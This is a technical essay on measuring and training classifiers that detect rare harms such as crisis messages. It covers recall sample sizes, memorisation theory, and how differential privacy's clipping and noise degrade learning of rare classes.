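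The choice of measure can change how two models compare. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. At default settings, the two had almost the same F1 on harmful requests, 88.8% for the classifier and 88.5% for DeepSeek. When each could flag up to 10% of safe requests, the classifier caught 88.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 87.3%. At a limit of 5%, the classifier caught 78.6% and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so many harmful requests score about the same as the safe ones it wrongly flags, and a threshold strict enough to clear those safe requests also misses the harmful ones.

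Results at a fixed threshold don't separate the two kinds of loss. da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the extra weight for rare categories and kept the threshold at 0.5. The share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. Because both shares fell, a lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost recall. An experiment on private training that keeps the threshold at 0.5 would have the same ambiguity.

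A loss in one category can also be hidden in the total, even when resetting that category's threshold would correct it. If privacy noise lowers the scores for self-harm but not for other categories, self-harm recall will fall sharply for an operator who uses one threshold for everything. An operator with a separate threshold for each category can lower the self-harm threshold, but must then allow fewer false alarms in another category to offset the extra ones.

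Setting a threshold to meet a false-positive limit requires only harmless conversations, which every service has in abundance, but it requires many of them. da Cruz Filho and colleagues reserved 600 harmless prompts, enough to estimate a rate of a few per cent, but at a rate of 0.1% fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 600. They also chose not to tune their thresholds, because their tuning data contained no harmless prompts and tuning would have lowered every threshold without measuring the increase in false alarms.

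### How many harmful examples a test needs

The number of harmful examples limits how precisely recall can be measured. If a classifier catches 18 of 20 crises, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Both classifiers in the worked example could produce that result. Verily's filter caught 119 of 126 messages about suicide, and its interval still runs from 89.0% to 97.3%. Ovalle and colleagues had between 48 and 157 harmful items per category. Their classifier caught 70 of 93 self-harm requests, an interval of about 66% to 83%.

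Comparing two classifiers takes more examples than measuring one. If each is tested on its own sample, the number of harmful examples needed per classifier is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true recalls. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a drop from 90% to 70%, the formula gives about 60. For a drop from 90% to 85%, which still means half as many misses again, it gives about 680.

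Testing both classifiers on the same examples reduces the number needed, because only the cases where they disagree carry information about the difference. If the ordinary classifier alone caught 7% of the crises and the private one alone caught 2%, about 280 crisis examples would be enough. In the most favourable case, where the net loss is the same but the private classifier catches nothing that the ordinary one misses, about 155 would be enough. SafeUT has 117 emergency referrals, its gravest category, which is too few even for that test if all of them were kept for testing.

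A large service could collect more cases, but if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to read 6.8 million randomly chosen conversations to find 680. Using an existing classifier to pick out candidates would reduce the reading, but it would leave out the cases the classifier misses, which are the ones the test is for.

*Beyond Simulations* shows how little a modest random sample can establish. Clinicians reviewed 600 of 20,000 conversations with the Ash chatbot without seeing the classifier's decisions. They looked for cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in which neither the classifier nor the chatbot had provided crisis resources. The researchers reported the result as an upper limit, using the rule that if a sample of $n$ contains no failures, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations. But if crises made up 0.55% of conversations,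 as they did of messages at Cerebral, that limit would be compatible with missing nine in ten of them.

### Chance in private training

Even a perfect test measures only one trained classifier, and the noise added in private training can make results vary more from one run to the next. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) reports training the same image classifier 500 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 3.6 percentage points without privacy and by 5.6 points at $\varepsilon = 4$. Fine-tuning a model that had already learned from other images reduced the spread to 0.2 points without privacy and 0.3 at $\varepsilon = 4$, although it was still 1.2 points at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

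These differences are in overall accuracy on classes of equal size, and they are probably larger for a rare category. *NoEsis* (2025) reports five private training runs of a language model adapted to several programming languages. Accuracy varied least between runs for Python, which had the most data, and more for Go, which had little. Five runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but one would expect more variation with fewer examples to average out the noise.

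Showing that privacy hurts a rare category therefore requires several runs of each method. The 2025 comparison of seeds gives a rule of thumb of $16/d^2$ runs, where $d$ is the difference in average performance divided by the run-to-run standard deviation. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 64. Few researchers will do this many because private training is slow. The comparison itself mostly used three runs, which are enough to detect only large effects.

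Averages over runs can hide what happens to individuals. For *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023), Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues trained 5,000 private classifiers on the same mammography records, changing only the privacy noise. One record described a 56-year-old with a malignant tumour. About one in six of the classifiers called it benign at $\varepsilon = 2.5$ (a figure derived from the paper's measure of disagreement), and 42% did at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Average disagreement across patients was fairly low, so the group results gave little sign of cases like this.

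The researchers measure disagreement as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of classifiers that flag the record. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. On artificial data, a loss of only one percentage point of accuracy could come with disagreement of 0.8 for some examples, or a split of roughly 72 to 28. A crisis classifier with a recall of 80% might therefore miss the same fifth of patients in crisis each time the company retrained it, or a different fifth. The number of missed patients is the same, but in the second case whether a particular patient gets help depends partly on random numbers unrelated to what the patient wrote.

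The company can't simply train ten private classifiers and keep the one that catches the most crises, because the privacy losses of all ten would add up.

### The privacy cost of testing

Publishing test results may also reveal something about the people in the test set. Xu and Cormode note that even a curve of recall against false positives can do so. Test results use no privacy budget if they stay inside the team and influence nothing it releases. Using different patients for testing and training keeps the two privacy losses from adding up for any one person, but the test patients need protection too.

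Noise added for privacy distorts measured recall most when the harm is rare. Suppose a service publishes the number of crises its classifier caught. One message can change that count by at most one, so the standard method for differential privacy adds random noise with a standard deviation of about $1.4/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, with 680 crises in the test set, the noise typically changes measured recall by about 0.2 percentage points, which hardly matters. With 20 crises, the change is about 7 points, on top of the sampling error. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 20 crises, it is about 70 points, which makes the result useless.

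Publishing a whole curve requires counts at many thresholds. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) describes an early method that uses part of the privacy budget to choose the thresholds and the rest to count true and false positives at each. Xu and Cormode's newer method lets hospitals or devices contribute to a joint curve without sharing individual scores, and its error was small in their experiments, even at $\varepsilon \le 1$. Their main guarantee for precision-recall curves assumes at least one harmful example for every ten harmless ones. When harmful examples are rarer, the error bound grows in inverse proportion to their ratio to harmless ones. At one in 10,000, with the roughly 100 points per curve they used, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible error.

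## The argument that rare cases must be memorised

There is a theoretical reason to expect a private classifier to do worst on rare cases. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) wanted to explain why neural networks that fit almost every training example, including the mislabelled ones, still do well on new data. He showed that when data contain many rare kinds of case, a model can get close to the best achievable accuracy only by memorising examples it has seen once. Differential privacy limits memorisation, so on such data it must reduce accuracy, mostly on the rare kinds.

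His argument has six steps:

1. Each class of data is a mixture of many subpopulations, which are kinds of case that resemble each other and share a label. Pictures of birds divide by species and camera angle. Crisis messages might divide by type of danger and way of describing it.
2. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so a training set contains many subpopulations with only one example each.
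3. That example may be the only clue to its subpopulation's label.
4. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations that will turn up again, and others are outliers that probably won't. The learner cannot tell which are which.
5. The learner therefore has to memorise the labels of all of them, or lose accuracy on the ones that recur.
6. Differential privacy limits how much a model can memorise about any one example, so a private learner loses that accuracy.

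One of Feldman's examples illustrates the fourth step, which is the least obvious. Suppose a team trains a model on 1,000 messages. Half of all messages come from 500 subpopulations that each account for one message in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each account for one in a million. The training set will contain about 184 single examples from the more common subpopulations and about 500 from the rarer ones. Memorising one of the 184 lets the model handle one future message in 1,000, while memorising one of the 500 helps with only one in a million. But the learner cannot distinguish the two groups, since each of the 684 examples is the only one of its kind in the training set. If it memorised none of them and guessed between two equally likely labels, its error rate would be about 9 percentage points higher than if it memorised them all.

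### Memorisation and the cost of avoiding it

Feldman defines the memorisation of example $i$, with content $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without example $i$, and $h$ is the trained model. Suppose a classifier labels the message "tired of being alive" as a crisis in 95% of training runs that include it and 15% of runs that leave it out. The message's memorisation score is the difference, 0.8. A note thanking a clinician scores about zero, because the classifier labels it correctly whether or not it is in the training set. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

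The definition concerns only the label, so a model can memorise an example in this sense without storing its text. The average score over the training set is almost exactly the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets 99% of its training messages right and 80% of new ones has an average score of about 0.19.

The cost of failing to learn a single example depends on how common its subpopulation is. The learner does not know that frequency, $\alpha$, but it can have an expectation about it. Given that a subpopulation appeared exactly once among $n$ training examples, its expected frequency is

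$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where the averages run over the frequencies that subpopulations can have. In the example with 1,000 messages, 184 of the 684 single examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, so $\tau_1$ is about 0.27 in 1,000. Feldman's main result is then

$$\text{error}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{errn}_S(A,1)],$$

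where opt is the lowest error that any learner could achieve with $n$ examples, and $\text{errn}_S(A,1)$ is the number of single examples that the trained model gets wrong. Each mistake on a single example adds its subpopulation's expected frequency to the error rate. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on.

When data have a realistic long tail, failing to fit rare examples raises the error rate substantially. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% when there are ten classes.

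### Adding differential privacy

To bring in privacy, Feldman considers how well a learner could guess an example's label from all the other data. Let $\rho$ be the probabilities of the possible labels given those data, and let $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ be the probability of the likeliest one. If nature draws the label $y$ from $\rho$ and the learner trains on the example with $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, then by his Theorem 4.8

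$$\Pr[h(x)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty + \delta.$$

The probability that a private model reproduces the label is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the best guess made without the example is right, plus $\delta$. If all the labels are correct, the model's error rate therefore exceeds the optimum by at least $\tau_1$ times the sum, over all single examples, of $1 - e^{\varepsilon}\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty - \delta$. The theorem applies even to a weak form of privacy that protects only the labels.

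He uses this to explain why privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. His example has ten equally likely classes, Zipf frequencies and a learner that cannot memorise any example by more than one half. This limit reduces accuracy as much as differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \ln 6$, or about 1.8.

| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the cap |
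|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| More varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

The cap raises error more than twice as much for the group with a fifth of the data as for the large group. The increase is also more than twice as large for the group that has as much data as the large one but five times as many subpopulations, which suggests that the effect depends on the number of examples per subpopulation. However, most of the inequality exists without any privacy protection. The small group's error is 9.5 percentage points higher than the large group's before the cap and 11.5 points higher after it.

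### Learning from a handful of examples

The argument works better with ten equally likely classes than with the two labels of a classifier that either flags a message or lets it pass. Feldman does not work out the two-label case, so the calculations below are not his, but they apply his theorem, and then the definition of differential privacy, to that case.

If "harmful" and "harmless" are equally likely, $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ is one half, and the theorem's ceiling reaches 100% when $e^\varepsilon = 2$, or $\varepsilon = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Above that, the theorem sets no limit. The definition of differential privacy still sets one, because it restricts both how far the probability of the right label can rise and how far that of the wrong label can fall. When $\delta = 0$, the two restrictions together mean that a private model can reproduce the label at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$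 of the time, which is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.97% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The same ceiling applies to an observer who starts at even odds.

Assuming even odds is also unrealistic, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 99.9% of unfamiliar messages are harmless, $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ is 0.999 and the theorem gives no limit for any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.001. Because the theorem averages over labels, we can learn almost nothing from it about the rare harmful label.

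The definition is more informative when applied directly to the harmful label. Suppose a classifier trained without any examples of a particular kind of crisis would flag a message of that kind with probability 0.001. By group privacy, the rule for groups of records, adding $k$ such examples to the training data can multiply that probability by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

At $\varepsilon = 1$, one example can raise the probability to at most 0.0027, which is useless for detection, and six can raise it to at most 0.40. For seven, the formula gives a value above 1, so it no longer limits the probability. Adding the examples one at a time and applying both restrictions at each step gives a tighter ceiling of 0.78 for seven examples, 0.92 for eight and 0.97 for nine. The same method gives the smallest number of examples at which the guarantee allows a classifier to flag 90% of such messages.

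| Privacy budget (ε), with δ = 0 | Examples needed before 90% recall is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 |

At the privacy budgets developers commonly use, differential privacy rules out learning from a handful of cases but not from hundreds. At $\varepsilon = 8$, it does not rule out learning even from one. If a private classifier is trained on several hundred similar examples of a harm and still misses it, the cause is the training method or the model rather than the privacy guarantee.

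But the examples have to be of the same kind. SafeUT's 117 emergency referrals might include dozens of kinds of crisis with two or three conversations each, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ a private classifier could not learn to flag any of those kinds reliably from that kind's examples alone. Under user-level privacy, $k$ is the number of people, so if only two users have described a particular danger, the ceiling at $\varepsilon = 1$ is 0.0074, however many messages they wrote.

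Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, prove that if the labels of different subpopulations are unrelated, any private learner with a small enough $\delta$ will often misclassify subpopulations with fewer than about $(\ln 2)/\varepsilon$ examples. With two equally likely labels, "often" means more than one time in six. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this result covers subpopulations with fewer than six examples, and above $\varepsilon = 0.69$ it covers none.

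They also describe a simple private learner that flips each training label with probability $1/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. With a single example, the label stays unchanged with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, so this learner reaches the ceiling exactly. At $\varepsilon = 1$, eleven examples are enough for it to be right about 95% of the time. But the learner is given each example's subpopulation, while a neural network must infer it from the text, so DP-SGD may need many more examples.

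### Evidence from image classifiers

Testing the theory on real data requires measuring memorisation. Applying the definition directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used a method that takes less computation. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given picture with those trained without it. This gave them a memorisation score for every training picture and an estimate of its influence on every test picture.

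On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised pictures therefore contributed more to accuracy than a random selection did, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures. The difference is modest, given that nearly a third of the data was removed.

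The theory also predicts that many test cases will depend on a single memorised example. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test pictures (2.9%) that were at least 15 percentage points more likely to be labelled correctly because of a memorised training picture. For 1,298 of these, only one training picture had an effect that large. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, 888 test pictures (8.9%) depended on memorised ones in this way. Removing the influential training pictures, which were at most about 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the dependent test pictures from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, nearly all of it because of the dependent pictures.

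Some of this effect comes from how people collected the pictures. Almost all of the pairs Feldman and Zhang found with the strongest influence, above 0.4, were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of these showed similar but separate scenes. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, they found only 35 pairs.

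These experiments remove examples, whereas a private learner keeps them and limits their effect. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to private learning. The researchers gave every training picture an arbitrary extra label and trained a small add-on to predict it from the network's internal features. The add-on can succeed only if those features identify individual pictures, and on ImageNet it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers then penalised the network for producing such features until the add-on did no better than guessing.

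On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered it. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset covers its range of cases thinly and hurts when coverage is good. That fits Feldman's theory, but the two experiments also used different kinds of network. Their measure also differs from his, because a network can identify a picture that it didn't need in order to learn the label.

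### Memorising irrelevant details

In Feldman's model, a learner takes one label from each example. In practice, a learner that has seen a single crisis message also has to work out which parts of it signal danger. Suppose a patient writes that they have cleaned the flat, given the dog to their sister and finally slept well. If the training data contains nothing else similar, this message alone does not establish which of these details would help a classifier detect later cases.

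Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) analyse tasks with this structure in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* In one of them, each example is a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to one of many clusters. Members of a cluster share the values of some features, and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one member of a cluster cannot tell the shared features from the random ones, so it has to retain a large fraction of both to recognise the next member. They prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must encode a constant fraction of the information in its training set, including details with no bearing on the task.

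They then showed that an attacker can extract this information. They trained classifiers on 500 examples with 1,000 features each, drawn from 500 clusters. About 17% of the features defined membership in each cluster. The attacker knew the label of a cluster with only one training example and tried to reconstruct that example by querying the classifier. The better of two simple attacks recovered essentially every feature from logistic regression and got 2.3% wrong against a small neural network. In one run, the attack could already recover almost 90% of these features while the network was still misclassifying nearly every new member of the same clusters.

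A large $\varepsilon$ helps less here than in Feldman's model. A private learner can retain only a little information about each example, and these tasks require it to retain more as the number of features grows. Brown and colleagues show that a private learner cannot meet this requirement when examples are long enough, even if $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the training set. The ceilings in the table of privacy budgets are therefore probably optimistic for a crisis classifier. They allow it to flag a message after a certain number of similar ones, but they do not show that any private method could learn what those messages have in common.

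The result depends on examples being scarce. With as many examples as clusters, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their cluster, but such examples disappear once the training set is larger than the number of clusters by a logarithmic factor. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to simple problems with two labels. A learner with only a few examples must also memorise an amount of information proportional to the number of features in these problems, and this requirement shrinks as the number of examples grows.

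### Objections to the premises

The theory applies only if some subpopulations have a frequency of around $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Feldman proves that without such subpopulations, failing to learn the examples that appear only once barely raises the error rate, even if there are many of them, because each represents such a rare case. He also assumes that cases are as common in use as in training, which is false for most safety classifiers. Crises were 31% of Cerebral's training messages but about 0.55% of its live traffic. If every kind of crisis were rarer in live traffic by the same factor, a kind with one example among the 721 training messages would make up about one live message in 41,000. Missing every such message would barely change the error rate, but it would have meant missing two or three messages in October 2022.

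Whether a rare case is worth memorising therefore has to depend partly on its severity, and not just on its frequency as in Feldman's theory. If missing a crisis is about 57 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless message, the weighting exactly offsets the difference between training and live traffic. With a higher weight, even some of the outliers Feldman classes as useless become worth memorising. The argument then depends on a judgement about how bad a missed crisis is, as well as on his mathematics.

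Information about how common each subpopulation is would help a learner only a little. Feldman points out that a learner with this information could ignore the outliers, and experienced clinicians may have some of it. The learner could then avoid memorising useless examples, but privacy would still limit how much it could learn from the useful ones.

Doubtful labels weaken the argument further, because a learner should memorise a label only if it is probably right. Feldman therefore multiplies the added error from not memorising a label by the probability that the label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. If clinicians' verdicts on unusual messages are right three times in four, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which halves the added error.

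Private training also does not harm all small groups equally. Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, into small subpopulations in two ways, using different sets of attributes such as hair colour. The subpopulations were similar in size both times, but private training disproportionately harmed the small ones in only one of the divisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) define the tail not by size but as the examples whose peculiarities a model trained without privacy uses most. They prove for a small neural network that DP-SGD has a higher error on these examples than overall, which is not very surprising given how they define the tail.

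The argument assumes that a single example may be the only clue to its label, which is its most doubtful premise for a modern classifier. Developers now usually start from a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text. That text probably included "tired of being alive" many times, and the model may represent the phrase similarly to other expressions of despair. In Feldman's theorem, this raises $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ towards 1 and the bound disappears. It also reduces the number of examples a private classifier needs. If the classifier would flag a message with probability 0.3 before seeing any similar training examples, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ the ceiling on that probability is 0.74 after one example and 0.91 after two. If it would already flag the message 90% of the time, training without privacy could improve detection only slightly.

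An experiment by Feldman and Zhang gives this objection less support than it seems to. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer thousands of times on random subsets. Only 38 pictures had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. But the frozen layers had already learned from all the pictures, so the experiment shows where in a network memorisation happens, not that a network can do without it. A fair test would use frozen layers trained on other data.

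Pretraining should help least with harms that public text rarely describes. A model trained on thousands of accounts of depression has probably been trained on far fewer about people who become delusional or dependent through long conversations with a chatbot. A model trained on ordinary text also classifies some early signs of dependence, such as thanking the chatbot or saying good night to it, as harmless. The few conversations that a developer has collected may be the only useful training examples of these harms, and in that case Feldman's argument applies with little change.

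## How clipping and noise weaken the learning of rare classes

DP-SGD can perform poorly on a class with hundreds of examples even at privacy budgets that would permit learning from one or two, so part of the drop in accuracy must come from the algorithm itself. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov separated the effects of clipping and noise in an experiment on MNIST's handwritten digits.

They made the digit 8 rare by cutting its training images from 5,851 to 500, and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. They chose 8 because an ordinary network already misclassified it more than any other digit, often confusing it with 9 or 3, so the rare class was also a hard one. With ordinary training, a small network of 431,000 parameters correctly classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, the comparison class. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, as did noise alone. Clipping and noise together,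 at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s stayed at 98%.

Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by four points, but the two together lowered it by 20. Unclipped gradients from the 8s were large enough to stand out from the noise. Clipping alone shrank them, but the network could still learn from them because there was no noise to obscure them. DP-SGD clips the gradients before adding noise, so the noise obscures the rare class's smaller gradients.

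With only 50 images of the digit 8, the network failed to learn the class at any $\varepsilon$ below 10. Differential privacy does not require this failure, since its definition would allow 90% recall from two examples at $\varepsilon = 6.23$.

### Signal and noise in one batch

Each batch in this experiment held 256 images, of which about 2.3 on average were 8s ($256 \times 500 / 54{,}649$). Clipping limited each gradient to length 1, so the gradients from the 8s would add up to a length of 2.3 if they all pointed in the same direction. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, so the signal was at most about three times the noise. A common digit had about 28 images in the batch, so its signal could reach 35 times the noise.

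Clipping also removed an advantage that rare classes have in ordinary training. When a network does badly on a class, examples of that class produce longer gradients, which move the parameters more. At the end of the private run, the average gradient length was 110 for the 8s and 11 for the common digits. A batch contained about 2.3 examples of the 8 and 28 of each common digit, so without clipping their total pulls on the parameters would have been nearly even, at about $2.3 \times 110 \approx 258$ and $28 \times 11 \approx 309$. Clipping reduced every one of these gradients to length 1, which changed the pulls to 2.3 and 28 and cut the relative weight of each 8 tenfold.

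The tenfold difference is probably somewhat too high an estimate for the gradients of individual images. The researchers measured the length of each class's average gradient, and averaging 28 gradients cancels more of their differences than averaging two or three.

The network also never got close to fitting the 8s. In ordinary training, the average gradient for each digit fell below 1 within ten passes through the data. In the private run, the average for the 8s rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes.

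Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) warn in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* that clipping may undo the effect of counting errors on the rare class more heavily. Counting each 8 twelve times would lengthen a gradient from 110 to 1,320, but clipping would still cut it to 1.

The arithmetic so far covers only the noise in the direction that helps the 8s, but the noise also pushes the network in every other direction. Over 431,000 parameters, its typical total length is $0.8 \times \sqrt{431{,}000} \approx 525$. The sum of the 256 clipped gradients can be at most 256 long, so the noise was about twice as long as the largest possible sum. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) reports ratios of 0.4 to 0.6 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 2.4 for language models, at the batch sizes that worked best. By that standard,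 the MNIST network had more noise than a well-tuned image classifier would, which may have made the loss on the 8s larger than necessary.

### Signal and noise over a whole run

Looking at a single batch overstates how much noise hinders private training. Over $T$ steps, a signal with a constant direction grows in proportion to $T$, while independent noise partly cancels and grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The MNIST run had about 12,800 steps. If the gradients from the 8s had kept one direction throughout, their signal would have ended up about 330 times larger than the noise in that direction, and the network would have learned the class easily.

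The gradient direction for the 8s changes during training because it depends on the current parameters. A step that helped with the 8s early on may be of little use later, after the noise and the gradients from the other digits have changed those parameters.

Extra steps also use up privacy. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the formula of Abadi and colleagues makes the noise $\sigma$ proportional to $q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, where $q$ is the share of the data in each batch. Suppose the rare class has $n_r$ examples and their clipped gradients all point the same way. The ratio of total signal to total noise in that direction is then

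$$\frac{T\,q\,n_r\,C}{\sqrt{T}\,\sigma\,C} = \frac{n_r\,\varepsilon}{c\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}},$$

where $c$ is the constant in the formula. The number of steps and the batch size cancel out, and so does the size of the rest of the dataset. What remains is the number of rare examples times $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ does as much damage as losing half the examples. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues find a similar limit for a single step. With the noise held constant and many steps, they show that a very small group's contribution has a ceiling proportional to its number of examples, whatever the batch size. Larger groups can then overwhelm it.

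The cancellation no longer holds when the noise multiplier $\sigma$ is below about 1. In that range, according to *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, the noise required for a given $\varepsilon$ hardly changes as batches grow, so larger batches help. Developers of private language models rely on this. Google trained the model in *VaultGemma* (2025) at $\varepsilon = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.61$ and about 518,000 text sequences per batch. A class making up 1% of those sequences would have about 5,000 examples in every batch. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites a batch size of about 283,000 even for BertTiny, a very small language model.

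A crisis service with a few hundred training messages cannot use large batches, because a batch cannot be larger than the dataset. On MNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the gap between the digits, but they left $\sigma$ unchanged, so $\varepsilon$ rose. Training for longer also raised $\varepsilon$ and did not narrow the gap.

### The cost of imbalance in a simple classifier

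The effect of scarcity is hard to isolate in neural networks, so Rosenblatt and colleagues work through a classifier that learns a single number. Suppose every message has a score, and the scores of crisis and harmless messages are normally distributed with different means but the same standard deviation $s$. The best threshold $\theta$ lies halfway between the means. To estimate it privately, the method clips all scores to the range from $-R$ to $R$, averages them for each class and adds Gaussian noise to both averages.

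Let $n_0$ be the number of harmless examples and $r$ the imbalance ratio, which is the number of harmless examples per crisis example. Their Proposition 10 states that if $R$ is large enough, the estimated threshold $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \beta/2$,

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le 2\sqrt{(V_s + V_p)\,\log(4/\beta)}.$$

Here $V_s = s^2(1+r)/n_0$ is the part due to sampling error from the limited number of examples, and $V_p = 2(1+r^2)\left(R/(n_0\varepsilon)\right)^2\log(1.25/\delta)$ is the part due to privacy noise. After taking the square root, sampling error grows with the square root of $r$, while privacy error grows with $r$. If crisis examples become 100 times scarcer while the number of harmless examples stays the same, sampling error rises about tenfold and privacy error about a hundredfold.

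With $n_1$ crisis examples, chance moves their average by about $s/\sqrt{n_1}$. Changing one example can move it by up to $2R/n_1$, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change. The table gives the typical errors of the two crisis averages for $s = 1$, $R = 8$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Crisis examples | Sampling error | Privacy error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
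| 500 | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 3.1 |

If the two means are 2 apart, the threshold should lie 1 below the crisis mean. With 50 crisis examples, the noise would push the threshold above the crisis mean about a quarter of the time, and the classifier would then miss more than half of all crises. With 5,000 examples, this would almost never happen.

The scarcity of crisis examples causes the problem here, and the ratio $r$ is only a way of expressing it. If a company added a million harmless messages and kept its 50 crises, $r$ would rise, but the error in the crisis average would stay the same. The proposition also covers only one method. Rosenblatt and colleagues give a lower bound for any estimator, but that bound includes only the sampling error, and they note that there are better private ways to estimate a mean.

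### Gradients that point the wrong way

In DP-SGD, a large majority can directly hurt the learning of a rare class, because clipping changes the direction of each step. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) illustrates this with three data points at −3, −3 and 9. The task is to find the number that minimises the total squared distance to them, which is their average, 1. At 1, the two points at −3 each pull the estimate down with a force of 4, and the point at 9 pulls it up with a force of 8, so the pulls balance. Clipping reduces each pull to 1, which leaves a net downward pull and moves the estimate away from the right answer. It settles at −2.5, close to the majority and 11.5 away from the point at 9. Clipping causes this error without any added noise, and more training steps would not correct it.

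The same thing would happen with the gradients from the MNIST run. Suppose the gradient for the 8s points north and the gradient for one common digit points east, with the strengths calculated above. Before clipping, the strengths are 258 north and 309 east, so the combined step points about 40 degrees north of east and helps both digits. After clipping, they are 2.3 north and 28 east, and the step points only 5 degrees north of east.

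*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi et al., 2022) argues that DP-SGD hurts some groups more than others mainly because clipping changes the gradient's direction. Clipping also shortens the step, but a higher learning rate can correct that. The error in direction biases every step the same way, so it builds up over training, whereas random noise tends to cancel out.

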